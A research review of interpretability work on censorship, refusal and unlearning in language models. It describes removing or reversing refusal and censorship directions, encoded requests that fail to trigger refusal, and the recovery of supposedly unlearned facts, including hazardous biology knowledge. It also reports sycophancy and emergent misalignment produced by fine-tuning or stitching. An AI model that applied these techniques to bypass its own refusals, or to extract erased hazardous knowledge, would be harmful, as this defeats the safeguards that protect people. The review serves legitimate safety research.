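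In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested whether new facts disrupt old ones more when their names are similar. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of up to a million invented places. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers. With a million new facts, recall of old facts fell 39 points from its peak when the new places had realistic names. With random identifiers, it fell no more than 4 points at any scale. With 10,000 new facts, the drop in recall grew from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more realistic.

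This confirms that overlap between keys matters, but not that the forgetting was reversible. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lost answers may still be in the model. In their theory, they also distinguish a shared effect, which fades as the model learns the new facts, from interference that accumulates. In that theory, both grow with overlap, so similar keys can worsen both temporary and lasting loss.

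The common-shift mechanism also doesn't obviously explain the first known case of spurious forgetting. Zheng and colleagues drew the new people's answers from the same pools as the old people's, as Palit and colleagues did with set C, yet recall still collapsed within 150 steps and hardly recovered without retraining. One difference is that Zheng and colleagues taught the question format in a separate stage after the biographies. The early steps on new people may have disrupted the model's ability to answer in that format, through some mechanism other than a common shift, without erasing the facts from the biographies.

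## Political censorship in open-weight models

Chinese developers deliberately train their models to withhold or slant certain facts about Chinese politics, whereas the forgetting in the experiments on returning facts was accidental. Many of these models have downloadable weights, so researchers can look for the withheld facts in models that people use. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares models' answers to 145 political questions. Models from China refused more often than models from elsewhere and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions.

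Greg Frank, chief scientist of the company MACE AI, is the sole author of two studies from March and April 2026 on how this censorship works inside the models. In the March study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), he proposes that it happens in three stages: the model detects a sensitive topic, routes it to a policy such as refusing or slanting the answer, and then generates the text. "Routing" here means a learned link between a topic and a kind of response, not the router in an MoE model.

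### Facts that censored models still hold

The best evidence that censored models retain the facts comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the treatment of Uyghurs. They used an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, to compile more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller Qwen model produced 26% of these facts. After the researchers fine-tuned it to be honest about unrelated subjects, it produced 73%.

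The fine-tuning examples did not cover the censored topics, so the model cannot have learned the facts from them. Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, which suggests that part of the gain came from weakening the effects of the censorship training rather than from teaching honesty. None of the methods Casademunt and colleagues tried removed all the falsehoods. The missing 27% may include facts the model never learned, since the list of facts came from another model.

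The censored models could also recognise their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the Qwen models judged it almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did.

### One topic, several policies

Frank tested nine open-weight models from five developers. One set of prompts has 24 questions on sensitive topics, each with a matched control question. Another pairs 32 questions with similar ones about Western events, such as a question about Tiananmen with one about the Kent State shootings of 1970. Human reviewers sorted 128 Chinese-language answers from four of the models into categories that could overlap.

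| Model | Developer | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Whether a model refuses can also depend on the language of the question. GLM-Z1-9B, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese, including questions about Tiananmen. The weights were the same in both languages, so the facts were still in the model when it refused.

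### Why a perfect probe proves little

Frank trained linear probes to distinguish the 24 sensitive prompts from their 24 controls, and they were 100% accurate at every layer tested in all nine models. But probes trained to distinguish food from technology were also 100% accurate. In Qwen3-8B, so were probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, at every layer from the third onward.

The explanation is simple algebra. An activation vector in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 entries, and the probe has a weight for each. To label all 48 prompts correctly, it is enough to find weights w such that

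xᵢ · w = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 48

where xᵢ is the activation for prompt i and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. These are 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless some activations are exact combinations of others, a solution exists for any set of labels. Suppose two prompts have activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). The weights (1, −1, 0) label them +1 and −1, and the weights (−1, 1, 0) label them the other way round.

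Testing the probe on prompts it has not seen is more informative. With shuffled labels, accuracy on such prompts falls to about 50%, the same as guessing. With the real labels, Frank trained probes on five of the six topics and tested them on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 93.8% and 100% in the eight models tested this way. Frank chose each model's best layer after seeing the results, which inflates the accuracy reported for some models. Averaged over a fixed band of layers, accuracy was 78.8% instead of 94.8% for GLM-4-9B, and 83.3% instead of 99.0% for Phi-4-mini.

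Even a probe that works on a new topic may partly be responding to the subject of China rather than to political sensitivity, because the sensitive questions are all about China and the controls are about other subjects. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) reduced this problem in *Refusal Steering* by including ordinary questions about China among the harmless prompts.

Frank ranks the evidence that a probe can provide in four levels:

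| Level | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The probe separates its training examples | The two sets of prompts produce different activations |
| 2 | The probe works on a topic left out of training | The topics share something that the activations represent |
| 3 | Removing the probe's direction changes behaviour | The direction helps to cause the behaviour |
| 4 | The errors after removal follow a pattern | The pattern indicates what else the direction carries |

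Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, shows why the second level is not enough. Probes could detect the sensitive topics in its activations, yet it refused none of the English questions and only 6% of the Chinese ones. (Frank left this model out of the main results because of problems with the data.)

### Removing the political direction

To reach the third level, Frank took the difference between the average activations on sensitive and control prompts, scaled it to a unit vector v, and changed each activation h to

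h′ = h − α(h · v)v

An α of 1 removes the direction, and larger values reverse it. For example, if h · v is 3, it becomes 0 when α is 1, −3 when α is 2 and −21 when α is 8. Frank's experiments on Qwen3-8B used values from 2 to 20, which reversed the direction and, above 2, also strengthened it.

Frank reports that three of the four models tested, GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, gave accurate answers after the change, but they had often done so before it. In a combined sample of 32 answers, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and partly accurate ones from 5 to 7, while evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. The result shows that the intervention left the models' knowledge intact, but there was little censorship to remove. The three models had refused only 4% to 10% of the sensitive prompts before the change, and Frank included one of them, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, as a Western comparison.

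Qwen3-8B, which had refused most often (24%), responded very differently. It stopped refusing, but only 1% of its answers were accurate. Frank says it invented facts 72% of the time. That figure combines answers about the wrong event (39%), such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, answers with the wrong date (20%), and vague, off-topic filler (14%). Another 19% of its answers were incoherent.

This exception is evidence against a clean split between knowledge and policy. If the direction only controlled censorship, removing it should have left the model able to state the facts. Instead, the model misidentified the event in the question. Part of the reason may be that Frank built the direction by contrasting Chinese subjects with others, so reversing it could push the model towards events in other countries. The strength of the intervention may also matter, since the percentages pool answers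 from several values of α and the highest value made the answers less coherent.

The facts are probably still in Qwen3-8B's weights, given what Casademunt and colleagues recovered from its close relatives, but changing one direction failed to reach them. A direction computed from a broader set of eight topics had much less effect even on refusals, which fell only from 24% to about 18%. Frank also repeated the experiment with separate prompts for choosing α and for testing it. The model refused almost none of the test prompts afterwards, but it had refused none of them before either, so this check provides little evidence.

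Other researchers have had more success with a larger model. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found a direction that controls how much a model censors, and García-Ferrero and colleagues refined the approach. On Qwen3-Next-80B, an MoE model, they reduced refusals of politically sensitive questions from 92% to 24%, counting evasive and state-aligned answers as refusals. The model still refused 99% of harmful requests. In two models with 4 billion parameters, the same method also reduced refusals of harmful requests, to 78% in one and 55% in the other. Political censorship may therefore be easier to separate from other refusals in a large model. García-Ferrero and colleagues did not measure whether the new answers were correct.

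They also found that their direction has many sizeable entries, and take this as evidence against the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. That does not follow, because a single direction can have thousands of non-zero entries, just as the toxicity direction in GPT-2 draws on many neurons.

Frank compared the political direction with a direction for refusing harmful requests and found them nearly perpendicular in four of five models. In GLM-4-9B, their cosine similarity was 0.93 at an early layer with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with another. Political censorship and harm refusal can therefore seem more or less connected depending on which prompts a researcher chooses.

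### From refusing to slanting

A censored model can give slanted answers instead of refusing. Frank asked three generations of Qwen models 16 provocative questions in Chinese and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score the answers for slant, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda).

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average slant of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
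| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

A test that counts only refusals would rate the newest models as the least censored. Slanted answers also make a hidden ability harder to notice, because the model appears to answer the question.

The trend is based on very few questions, and the slant scores come from one AI judge. When Gemini classified a different set of answers, it labeled 43 of them evasive, and a human reviewer agreed on only 14. Frank also found that small samples can be unreliable. With eight prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese topics more than Western ones by 88 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 9 points with 32 prompts.

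*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a separate audit, also found slanted answers. DeepSeek's model seldom refused outright, but it left out sensitive content and often used the language of state media.

### Recognising harm without refusing

If detection and response are separate, a model could still recognise a request as harmful after it stops refusing it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction makes chat models comply with most harmful requests and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. Many researchers then assumed that this direction also represents harmfulness.

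Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing activations at two positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting after the request. At the earlier position, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. At the later position, activations for the accepted harmful requests resembled those for accepted harmless ones. This suggests that the earlier activations reflected whether the request was harmful, while the later ones reflected whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions derived from these positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

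Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". The model replied "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

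The change to "Certainly" is stronger evidence than the unchanged "No", because a direction that only promoted refusal would not produce an affirmative answer. The unchanged "No" could mean that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement alone, or only that it promotes words like "No". Adding the refusal direction also produced "No" when the request was to make a bomb, which suggests that it can override a correct judgement in the output.

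Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its representation of harmfulness. The model kept its ability to recognise harm, but training removed the refusal that used to follow.

Later work suggests that the separation depends on the layer and the model. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families, but finds the two directions closely linked in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that a multilingual MoE model detects harm in its middle layers and produces the refusal later, along a nearly perpendicular direction. Individual experts in that model may also carry refusal signals. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes experiments on OLMo, an open model, which indicate that refusal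 draws only on the part of the model's moral judgement that concerns harm. Refusal in Llama seemed to draw on moral content more broadly.

### A head that triggers later heads

These studies separate recognition from response but do not identify the components that connect them. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for these components among the attention heads of Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, using 120 pairs of sensitive and control prompts per model. The Qwen prompts were about Chinese politics.

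Output attribution, a common way to find important attention heads, measures how much each head's own output favours refusal words over the start of an ordinary answer. It can miss a head that affects refusal through other heads. Suppose the second entry of the residual stream determines refusal. An early head writes (1, 0), and a later head reads the first entry and writes five times its value into the second, so it writes (0, 5). Output attribution gives the early head a score of 0 and the later head a score of 5, even though the later head would write nothing without the early one.

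Frank therefore also swapped activations between paired prompts, such as a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and one about the Berlin Wall in the same year. The model first writes a short answer to the control question. Let ℓ(s) be its prediction error on that answer after the sensitive question, and ℓ(c) its error after the control question. For a given head,

necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with the head's activation from c)] / [ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)]

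sufficiency = [ℓ(c, with the head's activation from s) − ℓ(c)] / [ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)]

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the head is made to behave as it did on the control question. Sufficiency is the share that appears when the head is made to behave as it did on the sensitive question. If the errors are 3.0 and 1.0, a necessity of 1.13% means the swap lowers the larger error from 3.0 to about 2.98.

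In Qwen3-8B, a head in layer 17 had the strongest combination of the two. Output attribution had ranked it only 149th of 1,152 heads on an initial set of 24 pairs, and 292nd on the full set. Frank calls this head a gate that triggers later "amplifier" heads, and tested this by removing it and measuring whether selected later heads contributed less to refusal.

| Model | Layer of gate head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that contributed less |
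|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effects are small but probably not noise, since none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the signs in the Qwen data gave a result as strong. But Frank swapped only ten of Qwen's heads, chosen by an earlier test, so a stronger trigger could be among the other 1,142.

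It is less certain that the swaps measure a route to refusal. An answer about the Berlin Wall is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen even if the model answers both questions freely, so a head that only carries the subject of the question could score well on both measures. In one run on the 120 political prompts, an automated check found nine refusals in Qwen's answers, while two human raters counted 22 and 44. For most pairs, the gap therefore probably had little to do with refusing.

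Removing the head is a more direct test, because Frank then measured how strongly later heads favoured refusal words. On only 20 pairs, removing Qwen's gate head reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average. Removing a random head at a similar depth reduced them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most.

None of these internal effects guarantees a change in what the model writes. Frank tested this in Phi-4-mini with harmful requests rather than political questions. The model refused all 30 requests both with and without the gate head. In a larger test scored by people, it refused 33 of 33 requests normally, 32 of 33 without the gate head, and 8 of 33 when Frank intervened on ten heads across several layers. In Gemma, intervening on several groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30. Refusal therefore depends on many components, at least in Phi.

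The same head can still matter when other signals are weak. Frank rewrote the harmful requests in an encoded form, and an automated check found no refusals in Phi's 120 responses. Restoring the gate head's activation from the plain version of each request brought back 58 refusals. If the automated labels are right, Phi's refusal mechanism still worked, but the encoded requests had failed to trigger it. The same experiment restored no refusals in Qwen3-8B, though the check had found that Qwen refused only nine of the plain versions.

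## Unlearned facts in dense models

Unlearning could leave a fact in a dense model's weights but disrupt the steps that retrieve it. The effect would be similar to expert selection shift, which cannot happen in a dense model because it has no experts to choose between. Researchers usually check for a retained fact with activation patching, but the patch itself can supply the knowledge they are looking for.

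### Stored values and the coefficients that use them

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked which parts of a model account for the effect of unlearning. They treat each feed-forward layer as a memory in which the neurons' output vectors, called value vectors, hold the stored information. The neurons' activations, called coefficients, set how much of each value vector the layer uses for a given input. Unlearning could work by changing the value vectors, the coefficients, or the information that attention brings in from earlier tokens.

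The researchers made Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 7B each unlearn ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. They used gradient difference or DPO, with passages from OLMo's pretraining data and from a replica of Llama's. They then restored one kind of component at a time, in five consecutive layers, and asked the model questions about the concept. They restored value vectors by copying back the original weights, and coefficients and attention outputs by copying activations from the original model.

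Their knowledge recovery score compares the models' scores for possible next tokens:

KRS = 1 − (error after restoring / error before restoring)

The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's token scores. If unlearning produces an error of 5 and restoring a component cuts it to 1, the KRS is 0.8.

| Restored components | Knowledge recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 |
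| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | above 0.3 |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at best |

Restoring attention in one layer also changes the inputs to later layers, and therefore their coefficients. When Hong and colleagues blocked this indirect effect, restoring attention reached only about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo. Restoring the last layers' coefficients alone still reached about 0.8.

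The near-zero result from restoring value vectors does not by itself show that unlearning left them intact. Suppose a neuron has the value vector (0, 3), and unlearning lowers its coefficient from 1 to 0. The neuron now adds nothing to the layer's output, so restoring its value vector makes no difference, whether or not unlearning had damaged it.

The coefficient result is better evidence. With the coefficients restored, the unlearned model's own value vectors produced something close to the original output. If training had turned the value vector into (0, −3), restoring the coefficient to 1 would have made the neuron write (0, −3) and pushed the output the wrong way. The vectors evidently still work in those layers, so the result supports changed retrieval more than erased storage.

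That distinction is not sharp, because the patterns that neurons respond to are also stored in the weights. If unlearning stops a neuron from responding to "Harry Potter", it may have removed part of the stored association, namely the link between the name and the value vector, even though the vector itself is intact.

The coefficients restored in the last layers may also carry an answer that the original model had already computed, as with any patch close to the output.

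### Measuring what the unlearned model still carries

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, patch in the opposite direction, taking activations out of the unlearned model. Their unlearning depth score (UDS) runs from 0, when a fact is fully intact, to 1, when it is as absent as if the model had never learned it.

The facts come from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. The main experiments use three versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The full model was trained on questions about all the authors, and the retain model had the same training without the authors in the forget set. The unlearned model is the full model after unlearning.

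The researchers first give the full model a question with its correct answer, and record the log-probability it assigns to the key words, such as "historical fiction". Two patching passes follow:

1. **Find the layers that encode the fact.** At each layer l, they replace the full model's residual stream with the retain model's, at the positions that predict the key words. The average log-probability of those words falls by aₗ. A large drop means that the full model's stream contained something about the fact that the retain model's lacks. Only layers where aₗ exceeds 0.05 count.
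2. **Measure what unlearning removed.** They repeat the patch with the unlearned model's residual stream, and the log-probability falls by bₗ. If unlearning erased everything that the layer had encoded about the fact, bₗ should be about as large as aₗ. If the layer still carries it all, bₗ should be close to zero.

The score for one fact is a weighted average over the layers that count:

UDS = Σ aₗrₗ / Σ aₗ, where rₗ = bₗ / aₗ, limited to between 0 and 1

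The weights give more influence to layers that encode more of the fact. Lee and colleagues give figures for a model that had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer, "historical fiction". The table shows the odd-numbered layers that count.

| Layer | Drop with retain model's stream (aₗ) | Drop with unlearned model's stream (bₗ) | Share erased (rₗ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
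| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

For these layers, Σ aₗrₗ is 0.862 and Σ aₗ is 4.249, which gives a score of 0.20. Including the even-numbered layers raises the score to 0.209. At layer 15, the retain model's stream cuts the typical probability of each answer token to 18% of its original value, while the unlearned model's stream cuts it only to 65%. By this measure, unlearning left most of the fact in place.

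A simpler method, the logit lens, gave the same case a score of 0.80, which suggests that the fact was mostly gone. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to an earlier layer's residual stream, so it can miss information that later layers would have to convert into a form the output layer can use.

To check the scale, the researchers scored models trained without part of the forget set. A 1B model trained without 10% of it scored 0.15, and one trained without half scored 0.50. They also compared 30 models trained on the forget set with 30 that were not, and found that a cut-off of 0.77 separated the two groups best.

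They then trained 150 unlearned models with eight methods. The table shows one model per method, which they chose for its balance of forgetting, privacy and general ability before considering UDS.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | UDS |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Imitate a copy of itself that gives the correct tokens lower scores | 0.87 |
| AltPO | Prefer plausible wrong answers to the correct one | 0.82 |
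| SimNPO | Make forget-set answers less probable, without reference to the original model | 0.74 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer | 0.69 |
| RMU | Move activations on the forget set towards a random vector | 0.67 |
| NPO | Make forget-set answers less probable than in the original model | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | Predict the forget set badly and the retain set well | 0.52 |
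| IdkNLL | Answer "I don't know" | 0.25 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO pass the cut-off. UNDIAL did badly on separate privacy tests, which check a model's outputs for signs that it was trained on particular text. A high UDS therefore does not guarantee that a model's outputs resemble the retain model's.

The ranking also depends on the training settings. Raising NPO's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 increased its score from 0.62 to about 0.82, enough to pass. It is therefore hard to tell from the method alone how deeply a particular model has forgotten.

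Averages can also hide differences between facts. One IdkNLL model scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on each of the other types, such as names and book titles. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but does not contradict a name. The comparison is less reliable, though, because there were only 21 yes-or-no questions and the retain model can guess many of the answers.

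### When the receiving model supplies the fact

The main objection to these experiments is that the receiving model may already have the answer stored in its own weights. If a patched activation contains only an author's name, a receiver trained on facts about that author can output the author's genre, and the patch will seem to show that the donor had stored it.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested methods that use one language model, the receiver, to describe the activations of another, the donor, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They taught the receiver facts about invented people, such as their countries and favourite foods. The donor, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, had never learned these facts. It read text containing the people's names, and the receiver then answered questions about them from the donor's activations.

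The donor had learned none of the answers, so the receiver should have got nothing right if its answers had reflected only the donor's knowledge. Its accuracy was between 12% and 50%, depending on the question and the method. Some of this could be luck, because each question had at most ten possible answers and one method counted several attempts. But any knowledge behind the correct answers must have come from the receiver.

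UDS is open to this objection because its receiver is the full model, which stores every fact in the test. The first patching pass partly controls for this. If the full model can produce the answer from the retain model's stream, the log-probability hardly falls and UDS does not count the layer. This may explain why it does not count the earliest layers in the "historical fiction" example.

The control is incomplete because the unlearned model was made from the full model. Its residual stream may still identify an author in a form that the full model's later layers can use. The retain model was never trained on that author, so its stream may lack this cue. The full model could then supply the genre from its own weights, and UDS would count the genre as knowledge the unlearned model had kept. A low score therefore shows that the full model can produce the fact when given the unlearned model's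 stream, which is a weaker result than finding the fact in the stream itself.

In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the missing knowledge may come from the donor. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) acknowledge the same limitation in their patching experiments on unlearned models.

### A receiver that never learned the fact

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid the receiver problem by patching into a model that was never trained on the forget set. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on all of TOFU and another on everything except the forget set, which is 5% of TOFU. For each token of a forgotten answer, they took the first model's residual stream at the final position of the text so far, inserted it into the second model at the same layer, and ran the second model's remaining layers.

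Without the patch, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly. It had never learned the facts, but it could see the question and the earlier part of the answer, and many answer tokens are ordinary words. With the patch, its accuracy rose to 100%, so the missing information must have come from the patched vector.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a model produces an answer in two stages. Up to a certain layer, it forms the answer from the question. After that, the remaining layers read the answer out, and a model that never learned the fact can do this equally well. They define the boundary for an input x as

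ℓ*(x) = the earliest layer ℓ such that patching gives the correct token at ℓ and at every later layer

For example, if patching fails up to layer 11, works at layer 12, fails at 13 and works from 14 onwards, the boundary is layer 14. Layer 12 doesn't count because patching fails again at a later layer. Success at the last layer is unsurprising, since almost no computation remains there, so the informative result is how early the boundary is.

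For tokens that the receiver could not predict on its own, the boundary varied widely between inputs. Kim and colleagues show the distribution but do not give a typical range in layers. They also provide indirect evidence that the variation matters. RMU normally acts at one layer for the whole forget set. When they applied it at a boundary estimated separately for each input, its forget quality rose from 0.09 to 0.39. Forget quality is a p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set, so a higher value means the two are harder to tell apart. NPO improved from 0.39 to 0.55, but each of these comparisons comes from a single run.

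These findings weaken the coefficient experiments as evidence that the unlearned model kept the fact. If a model that never learned a fact can read out an answer that another model has formed, then restoring the last layers' coefficients might work even after unlearning had completely erased the fact. The KRS of 0.8 is good evidence that the readout survived, but much weaker evidence that the unlearned model could still form the answer. A useful control would be to insert the same coefficients into a model that had never been trained on text about Harry Potter.

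The patching experiment in *TULIP* does not show whether the facts remain after unlearning either, because it uses activations from the model before unlearning. A direct test would patch an unlearned model's residual stream into the receiver that never learned the facts. If the receiver's accuracy rose well above 61%, the extra knowledge could only have come from the unlearned model. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, since the facts might still be in the weights without reaching the residual stream.

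TULIP is also the name of an unlearning method based on this boundary. It estimates the boundary with the logit lens and makes the residual stream there perpendicular to the answer token's output vector. On WMDP's biology questions, it reduced Zephyr 7B's accuracy from 65% to 37%. This was lower than with any of the five methods Kim and colleagues compared it with, but still well above chance.

Making the residual stream perpendicular to an answer's output vector could remove the most readable sign of the answer without removing the answer itself. For example, if the output vector is (1, 0), a residual stream of (0, 4) is perpendicular to it, but the second entry could still distinguish one fact from another. Storing the model's weights at 4-bit precision lowered TULIP's forget quality on TOFU from 0.89 to 0.30. The facts may have become easier to reach, or the lower precision may have disturbed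 the model in some other way.

### Recovery from the unlearned model alone

Some tests need no activations from another model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) divided each set of forgotten facts into five groups of 157, retrained the unlearned models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. One set contained the years of historical events, where knowing one answer is little help with another. Zheng and colleagues later used the same reasoning to show that spurious forgetting leaves facts in place.

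The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, retraining brought accuracy on the test group back to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This result covers unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the knowledge they were meant to keep.

The 88% figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because both models get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 0.60 on four-option questions, the retrained model would score 88% of that, or 0.53. After correcting for guessing, the original would know about 47% of the answers and the retrained model about 37%, a recovery of 79%. Retraining would still have recovered most of the knowledge, even though the retraining examples did not contain it.

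Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, left the unlearned models unchanged and trained a new output layer to read answers from each internal layer. They trained it on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. One question was what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John. After unlearning with NPO, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, but the new output layer read the correct year, 2005, from layer 28.

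New output layers recovered substantial information from the hidden layers after unlearning with gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. On hazardous biology, RMU looked better than NPO and SimNPO on multiple-choice questions, but it leaked more information when the new output layers wrote free-form answers. These layers might also learn what kinds of answers are likely, so the best comparison would be with output layers trained on a model that never saw the forget set.

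The same study shows why it matters that Deeb and Roger tested different facts from those they retrained on. Reisizadeh and colleagues also retrained their models on a small part of the forget set, but then measured how closely the models reproduced news articles from the whole set, including the part used for retraining. The SimNPO model's score rose from 13.9 to 78.9, but the original model scored only 56.3. Retraining must have taught the model some of the text or made it more inclined to recite, so surviving memory can't explain the whole increase.

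The retraining test is the best evidence that unlearning left most facts from pretraining recoverable, at least with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, but it does not show which steps had stopped working. For the invented facts in TOFU, UDS scores suggest that erasure ranges from almost none with IdkNLL to nearly complete with AltPO. Models learn those facts in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found signs that such facts are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. A high UDS on TOFU is therefore weak evidence that the same method would erase something learned in pretraining.

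## Running a fine-tuned model on its predecessor's activations

The patching experiments on unlearned facts move the activations behind a single answer from one model to another. In November 2026, Sharma and Trivedi used a similar method to study whole behaviours. They ran the later layers of a fine-tuned model on activations from the same model before fine-tuning, and checked whether the old behaviour came back. Prakash and colleagues had already swapped activations between a base model and its fine-tuned versions for one task, and called for tests on more tasks and models. Sharma and Trivedi's study covers 13 pairs of models.

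### How activation stitching works

Both models read the same text. At a chosen layer l, the researchers overwrite the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the earlier model's:

h_new(l) ← h_old(l)

The fine-tuned model's remaining layers then finish the computation and produce the next token. The researchers do this at every position, including those of the tokens the model generates. They call the method activation stitching.

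Layers after l receive nothing from the fine-tuned model's own first l layers. The result is therefore the same as running a hybrid of the two models:

output = New₍l+1 to L₎(Old₍1 to l₎(x))

where L is the number of layers. In a 28-layer model with a stitch at layer 7, the earlier model supplies the first quarter of the layers and the fine-tuned model supplies the rest. As with any patch, success close to the output means little, so the informative results are how early the old behaviour returns and whether the text still makes sense.

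Sharma and Trivedi say that a model has representational inertia at layer l if the hybrid behaves like the earlier model. Fine-tuning never trains the later layers to handle the old activations, so the hybrid could have produced gibberish. But most hybrids wrote coherent text, although Llama 2 7B often broke down when the stitch was more than about 30% of the way through the model. Other evidence also suggests that some layers are interchangeable. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that swapping blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models did little harm in the middle of the model but lowered performance at either end.

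### Sycophancy and truthful answers

Six of the pairs consist of an assistant model and its base model. Stitching made the assistants more sycophantic, meaning they agreed more often with opinions the user had stated. The rate rose most in Tülu 3 8B, by 80%. The change came 19% to 25% of the way through Tülu, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, but 46% to 60% of the way through the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models.

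The language model that judged the answers counted balanced, non-committal replies as disagreement. In one example, a researcher praises anonymous peer review. Qwen2.5-7B's assistant version gives a balanced reply, while the hybrid agrees. Part of the increase may therefore come from the hybrid hedging less.

Correct answers on TruthfulQA fell by almost half. When asked where it rains literally all the time, the Qwen assistant correctly answers that there is no such place, while its base model names Cherrapunji in India. The hybrid stitched at layer 13 of 28 answers that it rains almost constantly in rainforests, which is also wrong but differs from the base model's answer.

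The size of the drop is uncertain because the judge could be strict. When asked for a cure for insomnia that always works, one hybrid began by saying that what works for one person may not work for another. The judge marked this answer wrong, even though it marked a similar answer from the assistant correct.

Stitching also made safety-trained models refuse fewer harmful requests.

### Misalignment from bad medical advice

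Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in GPT-4o after training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Sharma and Trivedi used two Qwen2.5 assistants that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 35.6% of the time. Stitching in activations from the model before this training reduced the rate to 13.5% at layer 19, about 40% of the way through, and to 5.0% at layer 20.

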